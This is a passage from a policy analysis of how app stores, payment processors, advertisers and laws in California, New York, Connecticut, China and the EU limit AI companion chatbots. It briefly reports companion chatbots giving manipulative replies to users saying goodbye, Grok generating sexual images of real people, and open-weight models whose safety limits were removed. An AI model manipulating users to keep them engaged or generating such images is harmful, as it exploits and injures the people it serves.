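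Collective Shout's count is also doubtful. Players, not developers, assign Steam's tags, often as a joke, and the group did not answer when a reporter asked whether it had played the games. A PC Gamer journalist found 456 entries marked as removed or retired after the ban, but that figure included duplicates, add-ons and unrelated games. Collective Shout's founder said she had not wanted itch.io to hide everything and expected many games to return.

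A similar campaign against companion apps might work as quickly, because a processor earns little from a small app. Stripe's standard fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment, so it would earn about 66 cents on a $12.49 subscription. It would earn roughly $5 a month from a site with Seewa AI's revenue of $100 a month. That gives a processor little reason to defend the site against a complaint or to inspect it before anyone complains.

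Payment processors have missed worse material. In an article on Stripe's ban on sex work, 404 Media reported that Stripe collected payments for Civitai and Mage.Space, two AI image services that people used to make sexual images of others without their consent. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* later listed some of Civitai's image models among the things payment companies had marginalized.

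### Advertising

Since few companion users pay, a free app may depend more on advertisers than on card companies, and it also needs to advertise itself. Meta bans adult content in ads, but in April 2024 WIRED found thousands of ads for explicit "AI girlfriends" on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had kept buying ads for "nudify" apps after Meta removed earlier ones. Companies can at least see the ads they sell, while the Reddit comments and paid influencer posts that small developers rely on are harder to tell apart from ordinary posts.

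### Ways round

The simplest way around the app stores is a website. Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet". In the European Union and Japan, developers can also distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces. Apple's ban on sexual material does not apply to apps distributed this way, but developers must still answer its age-rating questions honestly.

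Losing card payments hurts more, but a business can survive it. DLsite, a Japanese shop for adult games and comics, first changed some of its labels to satisfy Visa and Mastercard. In April 2024 it suspended payments from both and from American Express, but still accepted JCB, a Japanese card. A companion site with mostly foreign customers could not rely on JCB so easily. It could go free and sell advertising, or take cryptocurrency, which fewer people use. Occasionally a business keeps selling what a gatekeeper objects to. In August 2021 OnlyFans announced a ban on explicit content, which its founder blamed on banks, but dropped the plan within days after its users protested.

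Open-weight models let people avoid almost every gatekeeper. Someone with a powerful enough home computer can download a free chat program and a model whose safety limits others have already removed, without involving an app store, host or card company. The company that released the model can't take it back, as Stability AI found with its image generator. Running a model at home takes some skill, and one that fits on a home computer is usually weaker than one in a data centre, so this probably suits enthusiasts, who may include 15-year-olds with good gaming computers, more than casual users.

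Services such as OpenCharacter, which let users bring their own model, divide the product between several companies. The site supplies the characters and the chat window, and the user pays a separate company for the model. The site's payment processor sees a subscription to a chat tool, while the model supplier sees the messages but may not know which site they come from. Each company could truthfully say that it does not sell an erotic companion.

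### How much use passes through Apple and Google

No published figure gives the app stores' share of companion use. Сизов (2026) reports in *Apple обмежує доступ до ШІ додатків для знайомств*, a Ukrainian report on Apple's new rule, that people had downloaded the leading companion apps 220 million times from the two stores by the summer of 2025. That shows the stores are a major route, but the figure leaves out websites, and many people soon abandon the apps they download.

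Perhaps half or more of Character.AI's users came through the app stores, though this is a rough guess. In October 2025 the company claimed over 6 million daily users, and its website received about 6 million visits a day. If everyone on the website visited once a day, nearly all its users could have been there. If they averaged two visits, about half the users were on the website and the rest used only the phone app. People who chat for more than an hour a day probably visit more than once. The user and visit figures come from different sources and may count people differently. Sites that sell explicit chat presumably get a much smaller share of their users through the stores, because Apple would reject them as apps.

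### What a gatekeeper can check

Gatekeepers can easily check what a product shows to everyone, but they have much more trouble checking private conversations and users' real ages.

| Limit | Who could check it cheaply | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 18+ rating for romantic companions | App stores | Websites, and teenagers using an adult's account |
| No explicit replies | Suppliers of rented models | Open-weight models |
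| Age check before paying | App stores and payment companies | Everyone who uses a free service |
| No explicit advertising | Advertising platforms | Influencers and comments |
| No manipulative replies to a goodbye | App stores, using test accounts | Changes made after the test |

Gatekeepers seem to have neglected the limit on manipulative replies most. If Apple sent 200 test goodbyes, as De Freitas and his colleagues did, to each of the 337 companion apps that were earning money in mid-2025, it would need 67,400 short conversations. Software could hold these conversations and flag suspicious replies for people to check. A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour on its own servers without submitting a new version of the app, so Apple would have to repeat the test without warning.

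Apple and Google might not want to know the results, because they take a commission on subscriptions sold through their stores and can earn more from an app that keeps its users longer. The Hollywood studios that owned theatres also profited from the films they policed, but they feared a boycott and federal regulation.

### Who should decide what adults may buy?

After the itch.io removals, the German trade magazine GamesMarket objected that payment companies were making themselves "moral gatekeepers". This complaint is stronger than the one against a single companion maker's refusal, because a shop that loses Visa and Mastercard loses most of its ordinary customers, who had no say in the decision. Itch.io's creators had no say or notice either, and Mastercard denied having made a decision. Apple is at least open about its discretion, quoting a judge's line about obscenity in its guidelines,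 "I'll know it when I see it".

Private companies can reply that nobody should force them to handle business they find repugnant, and that handling it may expose them to lawsuits. Their power has also done some good. Pressure from the card networks got unverified videos, some of them non-consensual, removed from Pornhub, though not from its rivals.

I find the objection much weaker for limits on minors than for limits on adults.

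Apple's 18+ rating still lets adults have a romantic companion, though they may have to prove their age. The payment companies' rules made paid games harder to find or buy for everyone, including adults who wanted *Last Call*.

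## Can the law turn one company's limit into everyone's?

A law can bind sellers that no app store or card company polices. One company's restraint could lead to such a law in three steps:

1. A company adopts a limit and shows that it can stay in business while keeping it.
2. Lawmakers write the limit into a statute.
3. Rivals have to adopt it too, so refused customers have fewer places to go.

American state laws on companion chatbots offer several chances to check whether this happens. *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, counts Connecticut's law, which the legislature passed in May 2026, as the seventh.

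### California's first law

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also publish and follow a protocol for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

Character.AI had already done some of this. In October 2024, the week Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, it announced a pop-up with a suicide helpline and a reminder after an hour of use. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 about three months later. Character.AI had shown that such measures were workable, but Setzer's death could explain both the company's changes and the bill.

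Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. Legislators then replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted video games and smart speakers, and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. The version that passed required less of rivals than Character.AI was already doing, at least on reminders.

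On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot unless they could ensure it wouldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Newsom feared "a total ban on the use of these products by minors", Newsday (2025) reported. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced its own ban, but California's next law did not copy it.

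### The law that OpenAI backed

The next bill, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. That September, OpenAI said it would let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off ChatGPT's memory and get an alert if the system detected acute distress.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child-safety groups published a letter headed "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", and the sponsors put the measure on hold. SB 1119 then built on the measure's framework, according to a July staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). OpenAI backed the bill in August. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly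 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on September 10.

Under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must, from July 1, 2027, turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications by default. It must also limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to feel emotion, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. For children, at least, these rules cover some of the clingy farewells that De Freitas and his colleagues measured.

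SB 1119 is the clearest case of a companion law that includes a company's existing practices, because OpenAI had announced linked accounts, memory controls and distress alerts a year earlier. The two-hour limit also matches the one Character.AI set when it began closing chat to minors, though that may be a coincidence.

Other people shaped the text too. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies asking for measures including outside audits and conversations suited to a user's age. The committee staff's summary of the June version of SB 1119 did not mention romance. Staff suggested aligning the bill with a New York bill that prohibited simulated relationships, and the final law covers romance. The ballot measure contained a similar limit, so the idea could have come from either.

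Some late changes favored companies. The June version required yearly audits and allowed punitive damages. The final law drops the punitive damages and requires audits every two years, starting in 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. Character.AI would have brought in about $64 million in a year if every month had matched its best, and Replika earns less than that. Until 2032, the audits will therefore apply to companies the size of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and probably to no specialist companion maker.

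A company that bars children avoids most of the other duties. It must still determine users' ages, mainly from a signal that phones and computers will send under another California law, and publish how it does so. The signal gives only an age bracket, which a parent enters when setting up the device. California rejected a ban on companions for minors, but its law makes barring them the cheapest way for a small company to comply.

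The law sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue for actual harm. For a site with Seewa AI's revenue of $100 a month, one negligent violation affecting ten Californian children could bring a penalty of up to $50,000, more than 40 years of revenue.

The text also seems to leave a six-month gap, because it deletes SB 243's rules for minors, apparently from January 2027, before the new duties start.

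### New York and Connecticut

New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, resembles SB 243. Its second, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, goes much further. From January 1, 2027, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from offering twelve features to minors. A chatbot talking with them may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, imply a personal relationship, offer its own opinions, flatter the user or produce sexually explicit material. It also may not use personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session.

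Adults can use all of these features, but only after an age check that doesn't rely on the user's word. The law covers any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with narrow exceptions such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes this definition as broad but reports finding no ruling on whether it includes general assistants. If it does, ChatGPT would have to check New Yorkers' ages before offering them any of these features, including compliments.

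New York lawmakers introduced the bill in January 2026, when they could already point to Character.AI's ban and OpenAI's principles for teenagers. But its wording builds on AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed, according to the California committee's staff. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the New York bill, credits lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, not "the industry it regulates". The bill may even have influenced OpenAI. The legislature had passed it by early June, and in August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has similar limits on romance and claims of feeling. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and the California bill, so New York's part in that decision is uncertain.

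The Business Council, a New York lobby group, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would forbid an AI tutor to say "I think you did a great job on that answer". It also opposed a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" and a right for injured users to sue for punitive damages. Neither is in the final law, which only the attorney general can enforce. The final law keeps the rule against personal opinions, so the tutor's compliment might still be illegal.

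Connecticut's SB 5 came from the governor, the attorney general and a state senator, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) reports that it bars companies from offering under-18s chatbots capable of erotic conversation. DLA Piper calls it a "potential ban" on providing chatbots to children at all. Its reach will depend largely on how strictly the state judges what a chatbot could be made to do, a difficulty that also led Newsom to veto AB 1064. Character.AI, OpenAI and others already had rules against sexual chat with minors, so the law mostly makes enforceable a limit that companies had accepted but often failed to keep.

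### Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, the day before Character.AI announced a similar ban, so they can't have been copying the company. The ban may have helped the bill through committee the following April by showing that a large companion maker could carry one out.

A rival proposal, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz's CHATBOT Act, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off notifications. These controls are closer to those OpenAI and Meta already offer. In late October 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

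### What lawsuits cost the others

Courts can raise rivals' costs without a new statute. In May 2025 the Florida judge hearing Garcia's case rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and let her sue over the chatbot as a defective product. The case settled in January 2026 before any higher court reviewed the ruling, but lawyers could try the same defective-product argument against other companies.

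Plaintiffs have mostly sued large companies. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. OpenAI already faced suits over users' deaths. SpaceX's $530 million reserve, which covers complaints about Grok among others, is the largest known sum connected with a company that loosened its limits. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry ordered seven companies to provide information but did not accuse them of wrongdoing, so by itself it caused them legal work and worry but no fine.

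In the earlier formula, these cases raise both the chance and the size of a penalty for a company that carries on. The increase is much larger for OpenAI than for the developer of HereHaven, who has little money for a court to award. Even Character.AI may not be able to pay everyone. Private lawsuits against an American company generally stop while it is in bankruptcy, and claimants wait with its other creditors for a share of what is left. States can still enforce their consumer laws, but the attorneys general who objected to Character.AI's sale did so over privacy, not damages.

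The December 2025 letter from the attorneys general reached Character.AI two weeks after the company had finished closing chat to minors. It also went to Chai AI and Nomi AI, two smaller companion makers. A companion maker that had kept serving minors thus received the same warning as one that had stopped, and had not yet faced consequences for its choice.

### China and the European Union

China's government wrote rules for the whole market. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of the 2026 rules, covering chatbots that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft barred obscene content and emotional manipulation and required a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship, but it did not forbid adults from having a virtual partner.

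The draft also required companies to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and barred them from obstructing anyone who wanted to leave. The ban on obstruction protected adults as well as children, unlike the California and New York rules on emotional tactics. If officials enforced it, a Chinese company could not gain customers by keeping the tactics its competitors had given up.

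The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The companies behind the leading image generators had blocked such requests for years, which showed that the limit was workable. But lawmakers acted after Grok generated such images, so that scandal probably did more to produce the law than the other companies' restraint. The ban doesn't cover romantic chat, but it does cover companion services that generate sexual images of real people.

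### Free speech and age checks

American companies can challenge these laws as restrictions on speech. California's committee staff quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI "operating on its own" can be stopped "consistent with the First Amendment". But he also warns that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of people, who could include its users.

Limits on sexual material for minors have the best chance of surviving a court challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adult sites check visitors' ages. New York's rules on flattery and opinions are more likely to be struck down, because they cover ordinary conversation and the court has rejected California's attempt to keep violent games from minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and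 prohibited behavior begins".

Age checks also affect adults. New York tries to limit the harm by requiring companies to immediately delete the information they collect and to offer at least one method that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. California's device signal collects less information. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes checking everyone's age but recommends a similar signal that parents could choose to switch on. A teenager may still appear to be an adult under such a signal if their parents never set an age or they borrow an adult's laptop.

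### One country, many rules

Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork of state laws. The two most detailed laws already differ in ways that affect product design.

| Rule for minors | California's SB 1119 | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Memory of personal matters | Off unless a parent allows it | Nothing from earlier sessions |
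| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excess | None |
| Time limits | One hour a session, two a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Who can sue | Prosecutors and harmed families | Attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

A company could build a version for each state or apply the strictest combination of state rules everywhere. Hollywood's studios faced almost a hundred censorship bills in 1921 and came to prefer a single code. Companion makers may also choose a single standard, which would extend New York's rules to states that never passed them. However, President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened states' federal funding, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

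### Who escapes, and who can afford to comply

Startups complained that SB 1119's risk assessments and audits would weigh most heavily on them. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this when a large company such as OpenAI supports a law, as Arco did with petrol. The audit exemption for smaller companies weakens the suspicion that the bill works this way. Still, a small company that wants to serve children must assess risks, build parental controls and test them on families every two years, all of which OpenAI can afford more easily. OpenAI's critics in California also worried that its ballot measure was too easy on the company, and Children Now, a children's advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes".

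Small foreign sellers are the hardest to reach. New York's attorney general can sue a company outside the state, but collecting a penalty from a lone developer in Paris or Romania would take time and cost more than the developer has. If only the better-known companies obey a law, as with the adult sites, customers move to rivals much as they do when one company restrains itself.
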